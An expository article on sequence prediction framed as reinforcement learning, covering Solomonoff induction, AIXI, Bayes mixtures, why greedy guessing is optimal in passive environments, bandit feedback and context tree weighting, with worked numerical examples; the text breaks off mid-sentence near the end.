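# Predicting a sequence one cannot influence, as a reinforcement learning problem, and the role of Solomonoff induction

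## The prediction task and the agent that faces it

Sequence prediction is the problem of guessing how a series of symbols continues from the part already seen. The symbols can be anything that comes in order, such as coin tosses, digits, letters of a text, or rainy and dry days. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to maximize reward in an initially unknown environment. Sequence prediction becomes a reinforcement learning problem if the agent's action is a guess at the next symbol and the agent receives a reward when the guess is right.

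Sequence prediction differs from the general reinforcement learning problem in that the agent's guesses have no effect on the sequence. A forecaster who wrongly predicts rain loses some credibility but does not change the weather. Much of the difficulty of reinforcement learning comes from actions with lasting consequences, which raises the questions of how much difficulty remains without them and whether an agent designed for the general case predicts as well as a pure predictor.

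### Where the problem came from

The general form of the prediction problem goes back to Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who was thinking about learning machines in the 1950s. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* recounts an exchange with John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. McCarthy thought that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input from which a given machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff suggested that predicting the rest of a sequence from its first part did not fit this description. McCarthy wondered whether a machine that had printed the first part might print a reasonable continuation if it kept running.

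Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed that almost all problems of induction, and perhaps all, can be treated as extrapolating one very long sequence. In one of his models, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer able to run any program) print it. The paper had few rigorous results. Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications* lists a much more rigorous one under 1978, a finite bound on the expected total squared error of the method's probabilities when any computable process generates the sequence.

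Solomonoff's predictor observes a sequence without acting on it. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined it with decision theory, the theory of choosing actions by their expected payoff, to define a universal agent now known as AIXI. Hutter meant the agent to cover prediction as a special case, but he reports in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that it does not exactly reproduce Solomonoff's predictor when it faces a sequence. This mismatch is a good reason to define the prediction task carefully, even though the agent cannot influence the sequence.

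### The interaction cycle

An agent and an environment take turns. At step t the agent performs an action aₜ. The environment then returns an observation and a numerical reward rₜ, and step t+1 begins. The *history* is the complete record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, or a probability for each action if the rule involves chance. The environment is also a rule, which takes any history and next action and gives probabilities for the observation and reward that follow.

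*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network, its observations are the readings of its cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The setup assumes that the agent and the environment are separate, and that the agent affects the environment only through its actions. Leike notes that this is accurate for a chess program but often false for machines in the real world, which are part of their environment.

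The *value* of a policy at a given history is the total reward from following it from then on, averaged over everything the environment might do. The *horizon* is the number of future steps that count towards the total, and changing it can change which of two policies has the higher value. For example, one policy might earn 0.5 at every step, while another earns 0.1 a step for ninety steps of experimenting and 1 at every step after that. Over 100 steps, the first earns 50 and the second earns 19. Over 1,000 steps, the first earns 500 and the second earns 919.

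An agent with a short horizon can do very badly. In chess, for example, if reward comes only at the end of a won game, an agent that looks just one move ahead for its reward would play very poorly, as Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It would still play poorly if someone refined the reward by counting the pieces on the board.

If the interaction has no last step, the total reward can grow without limit. The usual remedy is discounting, which makes a reward k steps ahead count γᵏ times as much as one now, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. Discounting imposes no sharp cut-off, but it creates an effective horizon, beyond which rewards carry a negligible share of the total weight. With γ = 0.9, for instance, all the rewards 44 or more steps ahead together carry less than one per cent of the weight.

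### Guessing as an action

In the prediction task, the environment produces symbols x₁, x₂, x₃, … from a finite alphabet, for example 0 and 1. At step t, the agent has seen x₁ … xₜ₋₁ and predicts a symbol aₜ. It then observes the true symbol xₜ and receives a reward rₜ, which is 1 if aₜ = xₜ and 0 otherwise. For a sequence that starts 0, 1, 1, 0, the first four steps might go as follows:

| Step t | Guess aₜ | True symbol xₜ | Reward rₜ |
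|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the table first guesses 0 and then always guesses the last symbol it saw. This crude rule is a complete policy because it gives a guess for every history. It does well on sequences with long runs, but on the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … it earns a point only at the first step.

Over m steps, the total reward is m minus the number of wrong guesses. Maximising value is therefore the same as minimising the expected number of errors, and results about one also apply to the other.

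When there are only two symbols, Hutter omits the observation because the agent can infer the symbol from its reward. If it guessed 1 and earned nothing, the symbol was 0. With three or more symbols, a wrong guess leaves several candidates, so observing xₜ adds information. Including xₜ in the observation works in both cases, though it is redundant when there are only two symbols.

The reward can also give partial credit. Suppose the agent must predict the digits of π in order and earns 1 − |aₜ − xₜ|/9 for each guess. If it guesses 6 when the true digit is 4, it earns 7/9. This is still a prediction task, because the reward depends only on how close the guess is to the true digit.

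### Passive and active environments

An environment is *passive* if the agent's actions make no difference to the sequence it observes. In symbols,

μ(xₜ | a₁x₁r₁ … aₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁rₜ₋₁ aₜ) = μ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

for every history and every guess aₜ, where μ is the true distribution, meaning the probabilities by which the environment in fact produces what the agent sees. On the left is the probability of the next symbol given everything that has happened, guesses included. On the right is its probability given the earlier symbols alone. Two agents with entirely different policies will thus face sequences with the same distribution, although one may earn far more than the other. "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it," writes Hutter, in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*: the probabilities do not depend on the action, while the loss from a bad guess does.

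The definition of a passive environment puts no limit on how rewards work, so a prediction task must also satisfy the condition that, given aₜ and xₜ, the reward at step t depends on nothing earlier. Without this condition, a betting shop could pay 1 for a correct guess but 10 for a correct guess made directly after a guess of 0. The agent's guesses still wouldn't affect the sequence, but it would have a reason to guess 0 even when 1 is likelier, because guessing 0 raises the reward for a correct guess at the next step. With the condition, a wrong guess can lose the agent only the reward for that step.

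A coin game meets both conditions. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads (0, 1 or 2) before the coins settle. The guess is the action and the number of heads is the observation. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise, so the reward is $1 or $0. With fair coins, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Over a horizon of 100 rounds, always guessing 1 has a value of $50, while always guessing 0 or always guessing 2 has a value of $25.

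If instead each coin lands heads with probability p, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 heads become (1−p)², 2p(1−p) and p². The best guess is 2 when p > 2/3, because then p² > 2p(1−p), and by symmetry it is 0 when p < 1/3. A player who does not know p can keep a tally of heads and change guesses accordingly. The tally is equally informative whatever the player guesses, so the player never needs to make a bad guess to learn about the coins.

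In an active environment, the agent's actions affect what comes next. A *bandit* is an environment with no observations whose reward depends only on the latest action, like a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that each pay out at their own fixed rate, unknown to the player. In a *Markov decision process*, the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation, called the state, and the latest action. A *partially observable Markov decision process* also has a state, but the agent receives only signals that depend on it, often noisily.

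Small changes to a board game's rules can move it between several of these classes. In one such game, a pebble sits on a ring of twenty cells, two of which give a reward, and a die roll decides how far it moves clockwise each turn. The player has no choices to make, so this is a passive process. If the player may choose between clockwise and anticlockwise before each roll, it is a Markov decision process. If the player also sees the pebble's position only through a display that is sometimes wrong, it is a partially observable Markov decision process.

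A predictor that has seen xₜ can work out what reward every possible guess would have received, so it does not have to give up reward to gain information. In a bandit problem, the player sees only the reward from the lever it pulled, so it must sometimes give up reward to try the others. Leike attributes much of the difficulty of learning for agents in general to this lack of evidence about actions not taken. An agent may know the value of its own policy quite accurately without knowing whether another policy would do better.

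The agent also cannot influence future states as it could in a Markov decision process, so no guess moves it to a better position or into a trap it cannot escape. But the prediction task does not assume the Markov property, and the next symbol can depend on the whole past. The symbols may also be the only observable output of a complicated process with hidden states. The predictor then has as much to infer as an agent in a partially observable process, although it cannot act on the process.

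### Bayes mixtures

An agent that knows μ can base its guesses on μ. One that does not needs probabilities from somewhere else, and a standard approach is to average over a list of hypotheses, each of which is a full probability distribution over sequences. The result is a *Bayes mixture*:

ξ(x₁ … xₙ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x₁ … xₙ)

The sum runs over the hypotheses ν, and the weights w(ν) are positive and add up to 1. The probability of a next symbol is the mixture's probability for the string with that symbol added, divided by its probability for the string so far. Equivalently, after each symbol, one can multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to that symbol, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The mixture's next prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions under the new weights.

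Suppose a coin either has two tails, is fair, or has two heads, and the agent starts with a weight of 1/3 on each possibility. The coin then lands heads twice.

| | Two tails | Fair | Two heads | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| After one heads | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After two heads | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The three hypotheses assign heads the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1. After the first heads, multiplying these by the old weights of 1/3 each gives 0, 1/6 and 1/3. These add up to 1/2, so they are doubled to add up to 1, which gives new weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6. After a second heads, the same multiplication gives 0, 1/6 and 2/3, which rescale to 0, 1/5 and 4/5.

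If the third toss comes up tails, the two-headed hypothesis's weight drops to zero permanently, the fair coin hypothesis has all the weight, and the prediction returns to 1/2. One mistake eliminates a hypothesis that makes definite predictions, while a probabilistic hypothesis only loses weight when something unlikely happens, as the fair coin hypothesis did during the run of heads.

The mixture's probabilities never fall too far below those of any hypothesis on its list. Before the first toss, it gave two heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/12. The two-headed hypothesis gave the same outcome a probability of 1 and the fair coin gave it 1/4, and 5/12 is more than a third of either. In general, the sum that defines ξ contains the term w(ν) · ν(x), and none of the other terms is negative, so

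ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x)

for every string x and every hypothesis ν. This property is *dominance*, and the error bounds for universal prediction rest on it.

Dominance helps only if the list contains the true distribution or something close to it. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, none of the three hypotheses is right. After one heads and one tails, only the fair-coin hypothesis remains possible, and the mixture will give heads a probability of 1/2 however long the tosses continue. Hutter assumes that the true distribution is on the list, and considers this a mild assumption if the list includes every computable distribution and gives high weights to the simple ones. The Solomonoff predictor uses a list of roughly this kind, and AIXI uses its counterpart for environments that may respond to the agent's actions.

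## A sequence whose probabilities are known

An agent that knows μ can compute the exact probability of every possible next symbol from the symbols so far, so it only has to decide what to guess. Hutter proved in 2000 that an agent maximising its expected total reward on a binary sequence will guess the more probable next symbol at every step, whatever its horizon. An agent designed to plan ahead in any environment therefore makes the same guesses here as a predictor that does not plan.

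An agent can know μ without knowing the sequence. As Hutter points out, μ may describe an environment that is random in itself, or one fixed sequence about which the agent has only partial information. In the second case, the agent learns which sequence it is facing as the symbols arrive. The result needs a proof because it might seem worth giving up a reward now to learn this sooner.

### Why the horizon does not matter

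At each step, guessing the symbol a earns a reward of 1 with probability μ(a | x₁ … xₜ₋₁). The *greedy choice*, the action with the highest expected reward at that step alone, is therefore the most probable symbol. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives this argument for any finite alphabet. Guessing at random doesn't help. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.7, an agent that always guesses 1 is right 70 per cent of the time, while one that randomly guesses 1 with probability 0.7 is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

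An agent with a longer horizon also counts the rewards to come. Let Vₜ be the highest expected reward it can collect from step t to the last step m, given the symbols so far. If the agent sees each symbol after guessing, then

Vₜ(x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = maxₐ Σₓ μ(x | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · [r(a, x) + Vₜ₊₁(x₁ … xₜ₋₁x)]

Here r(a, x) is 1 if a = x and 0 otherwise. The sum averages over the possible next symbols x, and the maximum picks the best guess a. No reward remains after the last step, so Vₘ₊₁ = 0.

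The proof works backwards from the last step, m. Only the immediate reward remains at that step, so the best guess is the most probable symbol, and the value Vₘ depends only on the symbols the agent has seen. At step m − 1, the guess affects the immediate reward r(a, x) but not the later value Vₘ. It cannot change which symbols come, because the environment is passive, and it cannot change what the agent knows when it makes its last guess, because the agent sees the true symbol whatever it guesses. The expected later value is therefore the same for every guess, so the agent should again guess the most probable symbol. Vₘ₋₁ also depends only on the symbols seen, so the same reasoning applies to step m − 2, and so on back to the first step.

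For example, suppose the first bit is 0 with probability 0.6. If it is 0, the remaining bits are fair coin tosses, and if it is 1, they are all 1s. An agent predicting 100 bits would do much better if the first bit were 1, because it could then predict all the others, but its guess does not affect the bit. The expected reward from the 99 later steps is 0.6 × 49.5 + 0.4 × 99 = 69.3 whatever the first guess is. Guessing 0 first brings the expected total to 69.9, and guessing 1 brings it to 69.7. This difference of 0.2 does not depend on the number of steps.

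Discounting does not change the best policy either, because it multiplies all possible rewards at a given step by the same factor and so leaves their order unchanged. In an endless task without discounting, the total reward can grow without limit, but no policy has a higher expected total than the greedy one after any finite number of steps.

Hutter concludes that prediction involves no trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Exploration means accepting a lower reward now to learn something that raises later rewards, and exploitation means using what one already knows.

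### Value as a count of errors

The total reward over m steps is m minus the number of wrong guesses, so the value of the whole task is

V₁ = m − Eₘ

where Eₘ is the expected number of errors of a predictor that always guesses the most probable symbol. In the example above, the agent expects 0.4 errors on the first bit and 0.6 × 49.5 = 29.7 on the rest. That makes 30.1 errors in 100 steps, which agrees with the value of 69.9.

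No policy can have a higher value, so Eₘ measures how unpredictable the sequence is to someone who knows its probabilities. If μ allows only one sequence, Eₘ is 0. With an alphabet of k symbols, the most probable symbol at each step has probability at least 1/k, so the agent can expect at least m/k correct guesses. It can expect exactly m/k when all symbols are equally likely at every step, as with a fair die.

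The formula also gives the expected loss from a worse guess at any step, which is the probability of the best symbol minus the probability of the chosen one. A forecaster who thinks that a bit is 1 with probability 0.6 when the true figure is 0.9 loses nothing, because both figures lead to the same guess. One who puts the probability at 0.49 when it is 0.51 guesses wrongly but loses only 0.02 per step in expectation. An agent that does not know μ and must rely on an estimate, such as a Bayes mixture, can therefore make good predictions before its estimate is accurate.

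### When some errors cost more than others

People often make predictions to decide what to do, and some mistakes may be worse than others. Hutter illustrates this with a choice between taking an umbrella and wearing sunglasses, neither of which affects the weather. A loss is a negative reward, so the agent now tries to minimize its expected total loss.

| Loss | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
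| Sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.1 + 0.2p with the umbrella and p with the sunglasses. The umbrella is better when p exceeds 1/8. On a day with a 20 per cent chance of rain, the umbrella is better even though sunshine is four times as likely as rain, because its expected loss is 0.14, against 0.2 for the sunglasses.

With two symbols and two actions, the rule is always a threshold of this kind. Taking an umbrella instead of sunglasses adds 0.1 to the loss on a sunny day, and taking sunglasses instead of an umbrella adds 0.7 on a rainy day. The threshold is the first difference divided by the sum of both, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 1/8. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) gives the general formula and uses different losses, 0.3 for an umbrella in sunshine and 0.1 for one in rain, which raise the threshold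 to 1/4. When both kinds of error have the same loss and correct guesses have none, the threshold is 1/2, so the agent guesses the more probable symbol.

With more symbols, partial credit can have the same effect. Under the earlier scoring rule for digits, a guess earns 1 − |aₜ − xₜ|/9. Suppose the next digit is 0 with probability 0.4, 5 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.3. A guess of 0 misses by 3.3 on average, while a guess of 5 misses by 2.3. The best guess is the median of the distribution, which is 5 here, even though 0 is the most probable digit.

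The proof for longer horizons also works for any table of losses, because it does not rely on rewards being 0 or 1. If we replace r(a, x) with the loss and the maximum with a minimum, the action still cannot change the later term. Hutter notes that the table may even differ from step to step and depend on the symbols so far, provided the agent knows it in advance. If losses also depend on earlier actions, greed can fail even when the symbols don't depend on them, as in the betting shop that paid extra for a correct guess made directly after a guess of 0.

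### What a reward reveals

In the proof above, the agent saw every symbol. In Hutter's original proof, it sees only its reward, from which it can infer each bit. For example, the bit was 1 if the agent guessed 1 and received a reward of 1, or guessed 0 and received a reward of 0. Swapping 0 and 1 in both the guess and the reward at any past step therefore leaves the implied sequence unchanged. Hutter shows by backward induction that the swap also leaves the later value unchanged. The agent will know the true bit afterwards whichever bit it guesses, so the later value again does not affect which guess is best.

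This depends on the rewards as well as on the number of symbols. Suppose the agent may also pass and collect 0.6 whatever the bit is, which is more than it can expect from guessing a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Passing reveals nothing about the bit, so an agent that observes only its reward might have to guess occasionally to learn about the sequence. Conversely, a graded reward can identify one of many symbols. Under the scoring rule for digits, a guess of 0 earns 1 − xₜ/9, which reveals the digit exactly, though a guess of 4 does not always do so because it earns the same for a 3 as for a 5.

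If there are three or more symbols and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong guess leaves several candidates for the symbol that occurred, so what the agent learns depends on what it guessed. Exploration can then be worthwhile even if the agent knows μ perfectly.

### Four possible strings

Suppose the sequence has two symbols, and the agent knows that it is one of four strings with these probabilities:

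| String | Probability |
|---|---|
| a, then b | 0.2 |
| a, then c | 0.2 |
| b, then b | 0.3 |
| c, then c | 0.3 |

The first symbol is a with probability 0.4, b with probability 0.3 and c with probability 0.3, so the greedy first guess is a.

Suppose first that the agent learns only whether its guess was right. If it guesses a and is right, the string is one of the first two, and the second symbol is equally likely to be b or c. If it is wrong, the string is one of the last two, and b and c are again equally likely. Either way, the second guess is right half the time. The expected total is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

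If the agent guesses b first, it is right with probability 0.3 and then knows that the second symbol is also b. If it is wrong, the remaining strings are a-b, a-c and c-c, with original probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Two of these end in c, so the agent guesses c, and the probability that the first guess is wrong and the second right is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The expected reward from the second guess is therefore 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the total expected reward is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. Guessing c first is equally good by symmetry.

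Now suppose the agent sees the first symbol regardless of its guess. If the symbol is a, the second guess has an even chance of being right. If it is b or c, the agent knows that the same symbol will come again. The expected reward from the second step is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 after any first guess, so the first guesses differ only in the expected reward from the first step.

| First guess | Expected total with reward only | Expected total if the agent sees the symbol |
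|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |
| b | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

With reward-only feedback, guessing b instead of a gives up 0.1 at the first step and gains 0.3 at the second. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore guesses a, while one that looks two steps ahead guesses b. If the two-step agent discounts the second reward by a factor γ, it should guess b only if 0.3γ > 0.1, that is, if γ > 1/3.

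The environment is passive in both columns, meaning that no guess changes the string. The proof fails at the claim that the agent knows the same things whichever guess it makes. Greedy guessing is guaranteed to be optimal only if the information in the feedback does not depend on the guess, though it may still be optimal without that condition. For example, when an agent predicts repeated throws of a die whose probabilities it knows, past throws don't help it predict future ones, so it gains nothing by exploring.

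Hutter finds the same difficulty in function minimisation, where an agent tries one input after another to find the lowest value of an unknown function. A greedy agent fails at this task. The agent's trials don't change the function, but they determine which values it sees, so Hutter considers the task almost as hard as the general problem.

### The price of seeing less

Reward-only feedback, often called *bandit feedback*, is common in practice. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) gives the example of a program that labels images, where a human rater says only whether the program's label is correct. If the program calls a fox a dog, it learns that the animal is not a dog, but not that it is a fox.

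An agent that sees only its reward, and not the symbol, can make more errors even when a greedy strategy is optimal. Suppose a sequence repeats one of ten equally likely symbols forever. An agent that sees each symbol after predicting it makes at most one error, and 0.9 on average. An agent that sees only its reward has to try the symbols one by one until it finds the right one, which takes 4.5 errors on average. No order is better than any other, so the agent gives up no immediate reward to learn.

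*Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a learner's mistakes can increase when it is told only whether each guess was right, instead of being shown the correct label. An adversary presents items to label, and the correct labels follow some rule from a class that the learner knows. With k labels, right-or-wrong feedback multiplies the fewest expected mistakes a learner can guarantee in the worst case by at most a constant times k, and for some classes of rules the increase is that large. This result is for learners that may randomise. For deterministic learners, earlier work had put the worst-case factor at k log k. With two labels the two kinds of feedback are the same, as in Hutter's argument for bits.

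The prediction task needs neither planning nor exploration, but some problems need planning without exploration. A shop that orders stock has to plan, because today's order affects what it can sell tomorrow, although it usually cannot affect demand. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies Markov decision processes like this, in which all the uncertainty comes from an outside process that the agent observes but cannot influence. It proves that an agent can learn to act well in them without exploring, even if it does not initially know the probabilities of the outside process. The shop, for example, can use its record of past demand to work out how any other ordering policy would have done. In the paper, a "greedy" agent chooses the action with the highest estimated long-run value, so it still plans.

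If the problem has only one step and no stock to carry over, it reduces to choosing an action given a known table of rewards, as with the umbrella. The agent can then take whichever action would have done best on average so far. Liang and colleagues also show that the agent can do without exploration only because it knows how actions affect rewards and future stock. Without that knowledge, an agent that never explores can keep losing a fixed amount per episode, however long it has to learn.

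However, a shop does not always observe demand. If it stocks ten loaves and sells them all, there may have been ten customers or fifty, and it could have learned more only by stocking more. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) compares the *regret* of an agent that sees the outside process with that of an agent that never sees it, in a model where each period's outside input is independent of the last. Regret is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. Over K episodes of H steps each, the lowest regret an agent can guarantee grows like H√(rK) if it sees the outside process and like Hr√K if it does not, up to logarithmic factors. Here r measures how many independent features of the outside process affect rewards and stock. Seeing the process reduces regret by a factor of about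 √r, or roughly ten when r is 100.

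## A sequence whose next symbol can depend on the whole past

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, where what comes next depends only on the latest observation and action. In the prediction task, the next symbol can depend on the whole past. This makes no difference to an agent that knows μ, but it makes learning the probabilities harder. An agent that has to learn them needs earlier experience that resembles its present situation, so it needs a way to decide which situations are alike.

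### Equal runs of zeros and ones

Suppose a sequence consists of blocks of n zeros followed by n ones, where n changes from block to block. If n is 2, then 4, then 1, the sequence is 0011 00001111 01. An agent that remembers everything cannot predict when a run of zeros will end, but it can count the zeros. After seeing the first 1, it can predict the remaining ones and the zero that starts the next block.

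A predictor that remembers only the last k symbols cannot tell when a long run of ones will end. After k ones in a row, it sees only ones, whether or not the run is about to end. Shorter runs can also be ambiguous. To be sure that there were exactly n zeros, the predictor must see the n ones, the n zeros before them and the 1 before those zeros, a total of 2n + 1 symbols.

For example, suppose n is 4 or 8 with equal probability, and each predictor knows this and guesses as well as its memory allows.

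| Symbols remembered | Expected errors per block |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 or more | 0.5 |

With the full history, the only uncertain symbol is the one after the fourth zero, which the predictor gets wrong half the time. A predictor with a memory of four sees 0000 at several points, and the next symbol is 0 twice as often as 1. It therefore guesses 0 and misses the first 1 of every block. It likewise misses the first 0 of every new block. With a memory of eight, the only remaining ambiguity is that 00001111 may be a complete block of length 4 or the middle of a block of length 8.

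If n has no upper limit, no fixed k is enough. Even with a limit, a long memory has many possible contexts, because k binary symbols can form 2ᵏ of them. A memory of 20 symbols, which can handle block lengths up to 10, has 1,048,576. Few of these occur in this sequence, but a predictor that starts with an empty table has no way to identify them in advance. It also has to learn each context separately, so learning to predict blocks of length 9 does not help it predict blocks of length 10.

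### The whole history as the state

Defining the state as the complete history formally restores the Markov property, because the state then contains everything the next symbol can depend on. Hutter uses this definition for his general agent, so the environment need not be Markov, fully observable or *stationary* (governed by rules that stay the same over time). The recursion for Vₜ in the previous section also treated the complete history as the state, since it assigned a value to every string x₁ … xₜ₋₁.

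When the state is the whole history, no state ever recurs. After t binary symbols, the agent is in one of 2ᵗ possible states and has never been there before. Ordinary learning algorithms for Markov decision processes rely on visiting each state many times, as Leike points out. A learner that keeps a table of what followed each state would find an empty entry at every step, so its guesses would never improve. Hutter (2014) makes the same point about the equations for value in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*. These equations relate each history only to longer ones, which rules out any method based on counting visits.

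To learn at all, an agent must either treat some different histories as the same or test hypotheses that apply to every history.

### Context tree weighting

Grouping histories by their last k symbols uses the same k everywhere, although some histories may need a longer context than others. A *suffix tree* lets the length vary. To predict the next bit, one reads the sequence backwards from the latest bit, taking one branch for a 0 and the other for a 1, until reaching a leaf, which holds a probability that the next bit is 1. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with three leaves, for sequences ending in 1, in 10 and in 00. After 1110, the leaf for 10 applies, and the probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.3.

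A learner knows neither the right tree nor the probabilities at its leaves. *Context tree weighting*, a method from 1995, uses a Bayes mixture over all suffix trees up to some depth D. There are 5 such trees for D = 2, 26 for D = 3 and 458,330 for D = 5. Averaging over them one by one would take on the order of 2 to the power 2ᴰ operations per bit, but context tree weighting computes exactly the same average with a number of operations proportional to D.

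It does this by keeping two counts for every context s of up to D bits, the number of zeros (a) and the number of ones (b) that have followed it. From these counts, it estimates the probability of another 1 as (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). If two ones have followed a context, for example, the estimator gave them a joint probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Let P(s) be the joint probability that the estimator gave to all the bits that followed s. The weighted probability W(s) is then

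W(s) = ½ P(s) + ½ W(0s) · W(1s)

for contexts shorter than D, and W(s) = P(s) for contexts of length D. Here 0s and 1s are the context s with one more bit of the past in front. The first term stands for trees that have a leaf at s, and the second for trees that look further back. Multiplying out the recursion at the root, where the context is empty, gives the sum over all the trees.

Take D = 2 and the sequence 00 11001100, in which the first two bits serve only as context for the rest.

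| Context | Bits that followed | P | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1, 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 0, 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 01 | 1, 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 11 | 0, 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3/128 | 21/256 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3/128 | 21/256 |
| none | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 35/32,768 | 511/131,072 |

The entry 21/256, for instance, is ½ × 3/128 + ½ × 3/8 × 3/8. The last entry in the table is the mixture's probability for all eight bits, which is the sum of the contributions of the five trees.

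| What the tree distinguishes | Weight at the start | Weight after eight bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 14% |
| The last bit | 1/8 | 2% |
| The last bit, and the one before it after a 0 | 1/8 | 11% |
| The last bit, and the one before it after a 1 | 1/8 | 11% |
| The last two bits | 1/8 | 63% |

The sequence repeats with period four, and the last two bits are enough to predict it perfectly. The tree that uses both bits starts with a weight of 1/8 and has most of the weight after two periods. The mixture then gives a probability of about 0.75 that the next bit is 1, and the next bit is 1. Each new bit changes the counts along only one path through the tree, so a tree of depth 20 requires 21 updates per bit.

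The method also has a guarantee. Suppose that a suffix tree with L leaves generates the sequence, and that its starting weight in the mixture is 2^−Γ. One can measure how well a predictor does by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the data, in bits. After n symbols, context tree weighting is worse than the true source by at most

Γ + L (½ log₂(n/L) + 1)

bits, provided that n is at least L. For the four-leaf tree above and a maximum depth of 20, Γ is 7, and the bound after 1,000 symbols is about 27 bits. It depends on the four leaves that matter and not on the million contexts that the depth allows. Veness and colleagues conclude that the total expected squared error of the probabilities grows no faster than log n, so the average error per step goes to zero.

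This covers sequences with a limited memory. The depth limit can be removed, but the time per symbol may then grow in proportion to the length of the history. Even without the limit, a context tree would have to learn each block length in the zeros-and-ones sequence separately.

### An agent that predicts with context trees

Veness and colleagues used this method to build a practical approximation of AIXI, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. The agent adds its own actions to the history but predicts only observations and rewards. To choose an action, it samples possible futures from the mixture and concentrates its search on the actions that look best. Its context trees covered the previous 32 to 96 bits of history, depending on the task.

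| Task | Steps of experience | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese in a maze, seeing only the adjacent walls | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, then open the other | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Play noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Play rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Play Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

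These results are optimal or close to it. In Kuhn poker, for example, no strategy can average more than 1/18 (about 0.056) against the opponent in the experiment. The agent did at least as well as U-Tree and Active-LZ, two earlier agents of the same general kind, on every task where Veness and colleagues compared them.

Rock-paper-scissors is the task most like sequence prediction. The opponent plays rock again after winning with rock, and otherwise moves at random. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so every move has an expected reward of 0 against a random opponent. But scissors loses to rock a third of the time, and the agent can then win for certain by playing paper. Playing scissors until it loses, then paper, earns an average of 0.25 per round, which the agent achieved. The agent's move affects what the opponent does next, so the environment is not passive, and a pure predictor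 would have no reason to prefer scissors.

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states, in which the agent sensed only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts when it had the power to eat them. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because a suffix tree for such data would need a prohibitive amount of experience. Predictors for images and sound now generally use neural networks.

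### Learned states

A suffix tree can group histories only by their most recent symbols, and some simple sequences need a different grouping. An example is a random sequence of zeros and ones in which every run of ones has an even length. After an odd number of ones, another 1 must follow; otherwise both symbols are equally likely. If the last k symbols are all ones, they don't determine whether the length of the run so far is odd or even. A predictor with two states, "odd" and "even", can keep track by switching states at every 1 and returning to "even" at every 0.

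Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that an agent should search for its own summary of the past, in the form of a map Φ that assigns a state to every history. In chess against a fixed opponent, Φ can return the current position. For moving objects in classical physics, it can return their last two locations. For independent draws with unknown probabilities, it can return the number of times each outcome has occurred. Returning the whole history always preserves the relevant information, but then no state ever recurs.

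To compare maps, Hutter uses the length of a code for the data. A sequence of n independent symbols of m kinds takes about

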